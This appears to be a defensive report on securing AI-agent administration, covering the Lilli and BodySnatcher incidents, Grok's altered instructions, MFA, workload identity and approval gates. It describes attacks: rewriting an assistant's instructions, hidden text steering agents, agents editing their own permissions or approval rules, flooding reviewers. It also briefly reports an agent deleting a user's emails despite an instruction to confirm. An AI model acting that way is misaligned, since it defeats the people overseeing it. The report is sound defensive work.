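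In a wider count reported by Sabin, Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 in October 2025. Nearly 114,000 were n8n deployments, and roughly 77,000 of those ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. Some of those deployments may have had other protections, and the scan didn't establish how many an attacker could exploit.

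### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an internal AI platform that its staff use to search company research and analyse documents. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack Lilli. According to CodeWall, the agent started without credentials and gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours.

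Lilli's programming interface had more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests, and its documentation was public. Twenty-two endpoints required no login, and one of those was open to SQL injection, so a visitor could run database commands through it. ServiceNow's login page also failed to protect its agents, because a flaw called BodySnatcher let outsiders act as other users of those agents.

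CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model, including the instructions that determined how Lilli answered questions and what it refused to do. These instructions were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. Consultants might then have received subtly altered financial advice from a tool they trusted. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed anything.

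CodeWall reported the vulnerability to McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints and took the public documentation offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data.

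The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, since CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have reached. McKinsey's statement covers client data but not the instructions or the ability to change them. The size of the exposure is less certain. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall didn't publish the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't confirm its account. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that analysts question whether the large totals are records CodeWall retrieved or just row counts. However, CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication.

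D'Angelo considers the Lilli incident an ordinary failure of application security that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right about the entry point. But the writable instructions made the possible consequences worse, and McKinsey could have limited those consequences separately. An endpoint that records searches needs write access to the table of searches, but not to the instructions. With a separate database account for each job, a flaw in the search endpoint would have exposed far less.

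### The change to Grok's instructions

No outsider is known to have rewritten Lilli's instructions, but someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

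xAI explained in a post, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, that someone had modified the instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person had circumvented it. The company didn't name the person. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, it also didn't explain how the change was possible or why it initially went unnoticed. Users spotted the strange replies, which continued for several hours.

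IT-Online quotes xAI as saying it would respond by publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, adding checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and setting up a 24-hour monitoring team. The additional checks address the cause most directly, provided software enforces them. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders spot a bad change, but only if the public copy matches the one Grok is using. The monitoring team can shorten an incident after Grok has started giving bad replies.

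This was the second incident in a few months that xAI blamed on an unauthorised modification, after one in February (The Decoder, 2025). Review also doesn't settle what the instructions should contain. In July 2025, users accused Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI itself told the chatbot to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

### Dividing the work among administrators

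An organisation can limit what one bad or compromised administrator does by dividing the work into roles. Five are enough for the firm:

| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Read an agent's instructions, model and list of tools | See credentials or change anything |
| Editor | Propose changes to instructions, model, tools and memory | Grant permissions or approve changes |
| Permission manager | Propose changes to agents' roles, credentials, logging and approval rules | Edit instructions or approve changes |
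| Approver | Accept or reject a proposed change | Write or alter the proposal |
| Auditor | Read all logs and every past version of the configuration | Change anything, including the logs |

The firm can set a static separation-of-duties rule, written ({Editor, Permission manager, Approver}, 2) in the standard notation, so that nobody can hold two of these three roles. Someone who steals an editor's login can then propose a new tool for the support agent but can't give the agent permission to use it. The permission manager should be able to attach a credential to an agent without seeing its value.

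Each editor role should cover only one agent, because a role covering all three of the firm's agents would combine their access. The copywriter could then be an editor of the support agent and have no rights over the finance agent. An agent should not normally be an editor, because hidden text in a document could lead it to propose changes to its own instructions.

Stopping an agent, by contrast, takes abilities away, so the firm could let all five kinds of administrator do it. A mistaken stop would delay some tickets, but waiting an hour for the one authorised person during an attack would probably be worse.

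Existing products support parts of this division. Google Cloud's *Access control* for Dialogflow CX lists separate roles for reading an agent, using it, editing its conversation flows and administering it. Assigning these roles in the agent console requires an additional role from the Google Cloud project, so someone who can edit an agent can't automatically add other editors. ServiceNow's *Playbooks roles* lists roles ranging from full administration to view-only access, including one limited to the triggers that start a workflow.

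A small firm may not have three people for the three conflicting roles. Two administrators can share them if the software prevents each from approving their own proposals. This is less secure because each can propose both a tool and the permission to use it, but a change still needs two people to take effect.

The firm also has to count people as editors if they can change an agent without opening its console. A database administrator who can write to the table of instructions can edit every agent that uses it, and so can anyone who can change the program that loads the instructions or restore the database from an old backup. The firm should either remove that access or guard it as strictly as the editor role.

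## Multifactor authentication for administrators, and what stands in for it with agents

Dividing the work among editors, permission managers and approvers helps only if the person logged in as the approver really is the approver. A password alone is weak evidence of that, so administrators need multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second kind of proof. This is usually a phone or hardware key that the administrator carries, and sometimes a fingerprint. A second password wouldn't count, because a thief could steal both in the same way.

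### One-time codes

Many administrators use a phone app that shows a six-digit code and replaces it every 30 seconds. During set-up, the server generates a random secret and displays it as a QR code, which the administrator scans with the app. The app and the server then both store the secret and never need to send it again.

To produce a code, the app counts the 30-second steps since the start of 1970. It puts the secret and the count through a keyed hash, a function whose output nobody can predict without the secret, and shortens the result to six digits:

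code = shorten(HMAC(secret, ⌊t / 30⌋)) mod 1,000,000

Here t is the time in seconds, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and HMAC is the keyed hash. At t = 1,796,000,000, for example, the count is 59,866,666, and it keeps that value for another 10 seconds. The server does the same calculation and compares its result with the code the administrator typed. A thief who sees one code can't work out the next from it.

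Clocks drift and people type slowly, so a server may accept the previous and next codes as well as the current one. Three of the million possible codes then work at any moment. If the server locks the account after five wrong tries, a thief who already has the password can guess a code with a probability of

5 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 15 in a million

Most of this protection comes from the limit on tries. Without it, a program trying 100 codes a second would need about 333,000 tries on average, or just under an hour. The limit works less well against a thief with many stolen passwords, because five guesses on each of 100,000 accounts would open one or two of them (100,000 × 0.000015 = 1.5).

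### Hardware keys and passkeys

A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone wirelessly. A passkey does the same job using a key stored on a phone or laptop or in a password manager. During set-up, the device generates a pair of keys for that one site. It keeps the private key and gives the server the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Someone who steals the server's public keys therefore can't log in with them, whereas someone who steals its secrets for one-time codes can generate every user's codes.

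A login takes four steps:

1. The server sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, together with the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it has one, the administrator touches the device or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint, and the device signs the challenge and the address.
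4. The server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

### Why a fake site can relay a code but not a signature

Suppose the firm's console is at agents.firm.example, and a link in an email takes an administrator to agents-firm.example. The fake site forwards whatever she types to the real console and shows her the replies.

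If she uses a one-time code, the fake site forwards it with her password to the real console within seconds. The console then logs the attacker in as her, because nothing in the code depends on where she typed it.

If she uses a hardware key, the administrator doesn't have to notice that a hyphen has replaced a dot. The browser passes the address agents-firm.example to the device, which has no key for that address and so signs nothing. Even if a faulty device signed anyway, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real console would reject it.

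This makes hardware keys and passkeys phishing-resistant. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness as codes from an app. The protection disappears if the account accepts a weaker method, because the fake site can show a false error for the hardware key and ask for a code instead. Administrators' accounts should therefore accept only phishing-resistant methods. Hardware keys are probably the better choice for people who manage agents, because many passkeys sync between devices through a cloud account, which a thief might take over.

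### How much MFA reduces account takeover

The most detailed measurement is in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a study of business accounts at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Specialists reviewed the logs of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without.

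Those reviews covered only a small part of all accounts. The researchers used random samples to estimate that the reviews had caught about 2.6% of compromised accounts with MFA and 0.2% of those without. Scaling up gave 59,414 compromised accounts with MFA and about 7.1 million without, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of each group. The reduction in risk is

1 − 0.0079% / 1.0071% = 99.22%

The result depends heavily on the scaling. The reviewers found ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, and scaling raised that ratio to about 119. Organisations that used MFA may also have had better security in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it was.

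A second test covered accounts whose passwords had leaked. Among 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried the leaked password, MFA stopped 98.56% of the attacks. App notifications failed in 0.97% of cases, app codes in 0.99% and text messages in 1.66%. The study gives no results for hardware keys, passkeys or administrators.

Attackers are more likely to single out administrators than most other people. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which login challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. The 76% figure is probably the closest guide for someone who manages agents, although most phishing-resistant methods have become more widely used since the study.

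Newer reports add little evidence of effectiveness. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) puts the reduction in risk at more than 99% but does not explain how it measured this. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), a blog post about the report, says that MFA can block over 99% of attacks, which is a different quantity. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the next edition lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards but gives no new figure.

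The 2025 report helps explain why the average is so high. More than 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft recorded from April to June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords, often by trying a few likely ones on many accounts. Token theft by malware made up 2.4%, and fake sites that relay logins made up 0.24%. Because MFA can stop nearly all the guessing, it can block almost all attacks even if it does much worse against the other two methods.

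Companies that investigate break-ins see those attackers more often. Cisco Talos (2026), Cisco's security research group, found authentication abuse in 65% of the cases it handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35% in the first. Attackers often got past MFA with relay sites, stolen sessions, repeated approval prompts or devices they had registered themselves. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that some organisations in the first-quarter cases had never turned MFA on.

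These percentages don't contradict the 99%. Talos investigates attacks on organisations that called for help, and doesn't count the logins that MFA blocked elsewhere. If MFA stopped 99 of every 100 account takeovers, the one that succeeded would still be recorded as a case of bypassed MFA. The figures also depend on who the clients are. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft investigated in the year to June 2026. Phishing accounted for over half of Talos' cases in the second quarter. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts email phishing at 6% of intrusions in 2025, with attackers moving to phone calls.

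None of these reports measures how well MFA protects the people who manage AI agents.

### What a login check leaves open

After the administrator logs in, the server gives her browser a session token, which the browser sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. A thief with a copy of the token doesn't need the password or the hardware key. A relay site can capture the token when the administrator uses a one-time code, and malware on her computer can copy it whichever login method she uses.

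The firm can tie each token to a private key stored in the administrator's computer, so that a copied token fails elsewhere. This won't stop malware that acts through the administrator's own browser. The firm can also end console sessions after an hour and have administrators manage agents from a computer they don't use for email. Microsoft's 2025 report recommends monitoring tokens continuously.

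Long-lived API keys, which act as passwords for programs, are another way around MFA because a management interface may accept one without a second factor. According to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), a Greek article on Microsoft's latest report, Microsoft's responders repeatedly see attackers take over a person's account, find API keys and use that access to gain more privileges. Help Net Security reports that attackers collected more credentials in 52.2% of intrusions that began with valid accounts. AI tools can help them search. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity used AI coding tools already installed on victims' machines to look for secrets, and leaked about 2,000 of them.

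Ending the administrator's session or changing her password may not cancel API keys that she or the thief created. The firm should require a fresh MFA check to create a key, give each key a narrow role and an expiry date, and accept it only from the servers that need it. After an account theft, it has to review every key the account could read or create.

Administrators sometimes lose their phones, so they need an account recovery process, which an attacker can also try to use. Google Cloud describes how a group it calls UNC3944 targeted IT help desks to get past MFA. Attackers also register their own devices on accounts they have already taken over, which can give them a working second factor even after a password change.

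Giving each administrator two hardware keys, one of them kept in a safe, would avoid most recovery requests. For the rest, the help desk should check the person's identity face to face or call them back on a number it already has, and a second employee should confirm the reset. Cisco Talos recommends restricting employees' ability to register new MFA devices themselves. The firm could require an existing hardware key to register a new device, or an identity check as strict as the one for recovery.

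Some apps replace the code with an "Approve" button. A thief who knows the password can send repeated prompts until the administrator taps "Approve" to make them stop, which security staff call MFA fatigue. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) cites research by Mahdad and colleagues showing that attackers could manipulate users into approving malicious logins even though the cryptography was strong. Limiting the number of prompts helps, as does making the administrator type a number from the login page into the app. But a fake site can also display that number, so a hardware key is still better.

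MFA also doesn't protect an interface that doesn't require it. In one case from early 2026, attackers set up Outlook to connect directly to a company's mail server, which bypassed its MFA product (Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026)). The remedy is to turn off old login methods and apply one central login policy to every route. For an agent platform, that includes programming interfaces, import functions and connections to chat programs. Someone should then test each route without a second factor, because a policy document won't show which routes were overlooked.

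### A fresh check before sensitive changes

Step-up authentication makes a stolen session less useful by requiring a new identity check just before a sensitive action. Trend Micro lets customers of its security console require a fresh code before anyone changes API keys, user roles or the settings for identity providers, the services that log users in. An agent console should have the same rule and extend it to agents' instructions, tools, stored credentials and approval rules, since anyone who can edit an agent can use its permissions. Someone with a stolen session could then read the settings but not change them.

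In Trend Micro's console, one check lasts 15 minutes, during which the user can start other sensitive actions without another code. If a console attaches the check to the session, a thief sharing the session can use the same 15 minutes. Even if an administrator makes only one sensitive change in an eight-hour day, so that the window is open about 3% of the time, a thief who can watch the session can wait for it. A separate check for each change would be safer but more annoying, and MFA already causes some friction. The 2026 paper on cryptographic properties cites an analysis of university logs in which more than 1 in 20 login attempts failed.

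Trend Micro doesn't require the multifactor authentication check when an automated workflow, which it calls a playbook, triggers a response. That exception makes sense because the response may have to run at 3 a.m., when nobody is there to enter a code. But whoever edits the playbook decides what will later run without a check, so a customer should turn on the option to require a code for editing.

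A fresh one-time code is as vulnerable to relay sites as the code used at login. Step-up authentication also doesn't stop an administrator from making a harmful change herself. Preventing that requires a second person's approval.

### BodySnatcher

Requiring MFA on the login page did not protect ServiceNow customers from BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), because the attack used a different interface. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025.

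Employees can reach ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside programs such as Slack. The outside program first identifies itself with a stored secret. ServiceNow can then link the person in the chat to an employee account, and the chatbot acts with that employee's permissions. ServiceNow added new connections of this kind for AI agents but protected them badly.

Every customer's connections used the same secret, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where those connections were active. The connections then required only an email address to link a person to an account. The software could have required a second factor at that point, but these connections didn't use that option. A stranger with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator.

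AppOmni considers the risk from this impersonation alone relatively small. The stranger could send the support desk a message in somebody else's name, but the replies went to an address the stranger didn't control. The flaw became critical because ServiceNow also installed, for its AI customers, an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for users and roles. Someone posing as an administrator could make this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent was active by default, so the attack didn't depend on the customer having put it into service. The agent's confirmation step failed because the requester and the approver shared a channel.

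| Missing safeguard | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| A separate secret for each customer, replaced regularly | One stolen secret would have worked at one company, for a limited time |
| Account linking that needs more than an email address | Knowing an administrator's address would not have been enough |
| A second factor during linking | The stranger could not have acted as the administrator |
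| A narrow role for the example agent | The impostor could not have used it to create accounts |

Limiting the agent to the permissions it shared with its user would not have helped, because the apparent user was an administrator who could create accounts. A second factor would have stopped the attack earliest. AppOmni warns, however, that setting the connection to require MFA isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts also has to perform the check.

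AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow had replaced the secret and removed the example agent on the systems it hosts, and had informed customers. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. The public record of the flaw appeared on 12 January 2026. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) also reported no known attacks.

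AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, though that ranking is hard to check. It also warns that customers can build agents just as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. AppOmni recommends reviewing new agents before they go into service and switching off unused ones. ServiceNow's own tools can list agents unused for more than 90 days.

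### Why an agent can't hold a second factor

Suppose the finance agent has to log in to the invoice database at 2 a.m. The firm could give it a password and a code generator, and the database would record a two-factor login. But for the agent to log in unattended, the firm would have to store both secrets where the agent's program can read them. A thief who copies that store gets everything needed to log in.

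A second factor adds protection because it is kept apart from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 1% chance of stealing an administrator's password and an independent 1% chance of stealing her phone. The chance of getting both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the password and the second factor's secret are instead kept in one store that the thief has a 1% chance of copying, the chance of getting both is 1 in 100.

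Moving the code generator to another server would stop a thief who copied only the first store, but not an intruder who controls the agent's program, because that program can request a code whenever it needs one. Sending codes to a mailbox that the agent reads has the same problem.

A hardware key that doesn't require a touch is more useful, since nobody can copy the private key out of it. An intruder who controlled the machine could still use the key, but would lose access once the firm removed them. An agent can get the same protection from a private key that can't be copied, without imitating a human login. An employee could also complete MFA at the start of a job and give the agent a delegated token, but that would prove the employee's identity, not the agent's.

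### What replaces it

Workload identity is an identity that a computing platform gives to a running program, based on what the platform knows about it. The firm then doesn't have to store a password for the agent at all. For the finance agent, it could work like this:

1. The platform starts the agent's program and computes a fingerprint of its code.
2. The program generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in memory or, better, in a security chip.
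3. The program asks the firm's identity service for a certificate, a signed document that connects a public key to a name. The platform provides a signed statement of which code is running and on which server. This is attestation.
4. The identity service compares the statement with a registry of approved agents. If they match, it issues a certificate in the finance agent's name that expires after an hour.
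5. When the agent connects to the invoice database, each side shows its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The database then looks up the agent's role.

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does. As with a passkey, the private key never crosses the network, and the proof for one connection doesn't work on another. The agent also checks the database's certificate, so it won't send invoices to an impostor.

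The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services. They also recommend keeping a trusted registry, denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison would catch an agent that somebody started for a test and forgot about.

The need for this is growing partly because MFA works. Microsoft found that as user accounts become harder to steal, attackers are turning to the identities of apps, services and scripts, which often have high privileges and weak protection.

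Short-lived certificates limit the damage if a thief copies a private key. A key that lasts a year and is stolen at a random moment stays useful for six months on average, compared with 30 minutes for one whose certificate lasts an hour. Removing an agent from the registry also cuts it off within the hour, because it can't renew its certificate. But the agents now depend on the identity service, and if it fails for more than an hour, all of them stop working.

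Mutual TLS proves only which key opened a connection. The Directorate recommends it so that nobody can later deny a call, but it doesn't sign individual requests. If the firm needs lasting proof that the finance agent drafted a certain payment, the agent's program has to sign that request separately.

More importantly, attestation covers only what the platform measures. If hidden text in an invoice steers the finance agent, the approved code is still running and the agent still gets its certificate. The same is true if somebody has edited instructions that the program loads from a database, unless the firm includes those instructions in the fingerprint. An intruder who controls the platform may be able to produce false attestation statements, so stricter designs have a security chip sign each statement.

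The identity service also becomes an attractive target, because an attacker who stole its signing key could create a valid certificate for any of the firm's agents. Microsoft calls the theft of a signing key the most catastrophic scenario in identity security. The firm should keep the key in a hardware module that signs certificates without releasing it. Anyone who can edit the registry could have their own program approved as the finance agent, so these administrators need hardware security keys and a fresh check before every change, just like those who edit the agents.

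## Human approval of configuration changes

Software can reliably hold a change until a second person approves it. Getting that person to examine the change properly is harder, and recent evidence is discouraging.

### One change through the gate

Suppose the firm wants its support agent to issue refunds. The agent currently has six tools, none of which moves money.

The change starts as a written proposal that names the agent and gives a reason. An editor proposes the refund tool, the permission manager proposes the permission to use it, and the approval gate combines them into one request. The running agent stays unchanged while the proposal awaits approval. If administrators could edit the live agent first and ask for approval afterwards, the agent might pay out refunds before anyone objected.

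The gate's software then shows the old and new configurations side by side:

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 6 | 7, adding "issue refund" |
| Permissions | Read customer records, draft replies | The same, plus refunds of up to £50, once a month per customer |
| Credentials | None for the payment system | A token that works only for refunds |
| Worst case | No ticket can move money | Hidden text in tickets could trigger refunds to 3,000 customers a month, or £150,000 |

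An ordinary program should produce this comparison from the stored settings. If the agent or the proposer wrote it, the most important line could be missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a prediction from work at Google DeepMind that attackers will use harmless-looking summaries, which exploit people's tendency to trust a computer's output.

The comparison also has to show effects, so the table includes a row for the worst case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts. Some prompts showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a script, and users who approved it authorised whatever the script contained. A configuration change shown only as "Refund tool: enabled" would be about as uninformative.

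Next, the software assigns a risk class, which determines how many people must approve the change. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the same criteria work for configuration changes. The refund tool belongs in the high-risk class because it moves money the firm may not get back. Fixed rules should set the class, because a hurried proposer would be tempted to choose "low". The software must also compare each proposal with the last configuration a person reviewed. Otherwise someone could raise the refund limit from £50 to £500 in 45 steps of £10, each of which looks minor.

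Separation of duties means the approver must be someone other than the proposers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person overseeing an agent shouldn't benefit from the output they approve. A manager whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly is therefore a poor choice of approver here, because issuing a refund closes a ticket.

The approver opens the request in a separate portal, preferably on another device, and confirms her decision with her hardware key. If she approved it in the console session where she does her other work, an attacker who had taken over that session could approve it in her name. A shared channel also caused the confirmation step to fail in the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow.

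Amazon Web Services (AWS) addressed a related weakness in February 2026. Its approvers log in through a central identity system, whose administrators could have reset an approver's credentials and impersonated her. AWS now emails the approver a six-digit code for each vote, which she must enter within 10 minutes and in at most three attempts (AWS, 2026). This helps only if those administrators can't also read or redirect her email.

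### Binding the approval to the exact change

When the approver agrees, the gate computes a fingerprint of what she saw:

h = H(agent, current configuration, proposed configuration, expiry time)

H is the hash function that produces the fingerprint h. The gate stores h with the approval and recomputes it just before applying the change. If the two values differ, the approval is void. The approver can also sign h with her hardware key, which creates lasting proof of what she approved. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends signing authorised commands and checking the integrity of agents' task definitions.

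Without this step, a proposer could get approval for a £50 limit and then change it to £5,000 before it took effect. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of the same trick in software development, where an attacker adds dangerous code to an approved change just before it is merged.

The fingerprint includes the current configuration because a change's effect depends on the rest of the configuration. Suppose the approver approved adding a refund tool because another rule restricts the agent to the customer who opened the ticket. If a colleague removes that rule the next day, the proposal is unchanged, but the agent could now refund anyone. The old approval no longer matches the current fingerprint, so someone has to review the proposal again.

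A hash covers only the text that goes into it. If the configuration specifies "the latest version" of the refund tool, the supplier can replace the tool without changing the hash. The firm should name an exact version, but that can't fully prevent this when the tool runs on somebody else's server.

### Applying, recording and undoing the change

A separate service checks the approval, the hash and the expiry time before applying the change. It is the only principal with write access to the agents' configuration. If administrators also had write access, they could bypass approval, much as someone at xAI circumvented the review process and changed Grok's instructions.

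The service records the comparison, the hash, the time and the names of the people involved, in a log that none of them can edit. An investigator can then see who approved the refund tool and what that person knew. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a human to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out, because an intruder could otherwise easily delete the log as a last step.

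Finally, the service keeps the previous version so that the firm can restore it. Restoring it removes the refund tool within a minute but doesn't recover refunds already issued.

An attacker could also misuse rollback, for example by "restoring" the version from March to regain a permission that the firm removed in April. The firm can safely allow rollback without fresh approval only if the older version was itself approved and gives the agent nothing it lacks now:

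P(old version) ⊆ P(current version)

It also has to loosen no other control, such as logging. Any other rollback should go through the gate like a new change.

### What the agent must not be able to change

An agent that could edit its own permissions could add the refund tool without a proposal, and hidden text in a ticket could lead it to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate says developers should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a default rule in one permission mode blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permission settings, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

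The ban also has to cover the approval rules and the list of approvers. An agent that can edit the rules could move refunds into a class that needs no approval, and one that can edit the list could add an account it controls. Either change would let the agent avoid human approval even though the approval system was working as configured.

People, too, must get approval to change the approval process itself, or an intruder can begin by switching it off. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains, for example, that once an approval team is active, its administrator can't change its members or threshold without the team's approval.

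An agent may also be able to bypass approval indirectly. An agent that can create other agents could create one with more permissions and pass the work to it. An agent that can write to the folder its settings load from can change those settings without opening the console. The firm should close both routes by denying the agent write access.

An agent's memory is an exception, because every new note is technically a configuration change but there are too many for people to approve each one. Keeping a separate memory for each customer limits the harm a false note can do. Notes meant for every session, such as a supplier's bank details, are few enough for a person to approve.

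People also have to decide in advance what needs approval, because an agent that decides for itself may not ask, even if no attacker has manipulated it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her emails. A manipulated agent could also ask too often. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that send reviewers so many requests that they stop reading them, so the firm should limit how many proposals from any one source can await review at once.

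### Expiry and emergencies

Suppose someone approves the refund tool on Monday, and the payments team finds a fault in it on Wednesday. If the change hasn't taken effect by then, the faulty tool shouldn't go into service on Friday on the basis of Monday's approval.

AWS gives a team 24 hours to respond to a request and counts silence as rejection. If silence counted as approval, a thief could submit a request on Friday night and wait for the weekend to pass. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, once enough approvers agree, the system automatically carries out the operation with the requester's permissions. It won't do so if the requester has lost those permissions while the request was pending, for example by moving to another department.

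Many emergencies call for removing an agent's access. If the support agent starts sending customers each other's addresses at 2 a.m., whoever is on duty can stop it without approval. Urgent changes that add access are harder to handle. For example, a delivery company might fail just before Christmas, leaving thousands of customers waiting for refunds while the approvers are on holiday.

The firm could let an on-call administrator make an emergency change alone, using a hardware key. The software would alert every approver immediately and undo the change after four hours unless a second person had approved it. It would also block emergency changes to the approval rules, the list of approvers or the logs. A thief who took over the on-call account could still do damage for four hours, so the firm should set a limit on total refunds that also applies in emergencies.

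Existing products offer little help with urgent changes. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that can't wait. Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company laptops and phones, doesn't notify approvers of new requests, so Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* suggests contacting them directly. Intune also blocks a second request for a setting while one is pending, so an approver may have to reject a colleague's routine request before anyone can submit an urgent fix to the same setting.

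### Approval in existing products

| Product | What waits for approval | Who approves | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Deployment of AI agents, skills and models, and use of MCP servers | An AI steward | Off by default |
| GitHub | Changes to a protected branch | A set number of reviewers | Administrators are exempt by default |
| AWS | Operations on a list that AWS defines | A set number of a team's members | Customers can't add operations of their own |
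| Intune | Chosen apps, scripts, policies, roles and device actions | Another administrator | No notifications |

ServiceNow's control is the only one of the four designed for AI agents. When it is on, nobody can deploy an agent until a person with the AI steward role has approved it, according to ServiceNow's *Explore Approvals*. A separate setting blocks the use of tool servers that no steward has approved. AppOmni, which found the BodySnatcher flaw, recommends turning on approval for agents. The control applies before deployment, so a customer should test whether later edits to an agent's instructions also require approval.

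GitHub suits firms that keep their agents' configuration in files. A firm can set up a protected branch, which nobody can change without review, and have the separate service load agents only from that branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes optional settings that cover several steps of the refund example. GitHub can record the exact differences a reviewer approved and cancel the approval if they change. It can also require someone other than the author of the latest edit to approve it, and require named owners to approve changes to certain files. The firm would also need to turn on the setting that applies these rules to administrators.

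By default, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss an absent reviewer's objection, so whoever proposed the refund change could remove the only vote against it. Administrators can restrict this right to named people.

AWS requires teams of at least three approvers and recommends setting the number of required approvals below the size of the team. Suppose each of three approvers has an 80% chance of responding in time, independently of the others. If all three must approve, a reasonable request gets through 0.8³ = 51% of the time. If two are enough, it gets through

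0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

of the time, and a thief still needs two approvers' accounts. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test request every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond.

### The attack on Stryker

An attack on Stryker, a US medical technology company, on 11 March 2026 drew attention to approval in device management. Intune lets administrators configure or erase a company's devices from one console. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who said that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new account with the highest privileges, and erased almost 80,000 devices within hours. They reportedly needed no malware, because erasing a device is an ordinary Intune command.

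A week later, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact changes such as wiping devices. It also recommended narrow administrator roles and phishing-resistant MFA. No AI agent was involved, but a console for managing agents is just as exposed to someone who takes over one powerful account.

Requiring approval could have stopped the mass wipe. If a company turns on approval for device wipes, Microsoft requires a second administrator to approve them, even when a Global Administrator requests them. But an attacker who can create administrator accounts may also be able to create an approver, so a company has to restrict membership of the approver group as strictly as access to the wipe command.

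Intune can require approval for changes to roles and to approval policies. Microsoft warns administrators to assign the approvers' roles before requiring approval for role changes. Otherwise, nobody may be able to approve the role assignments that the approval system needs to work.

### How well people review

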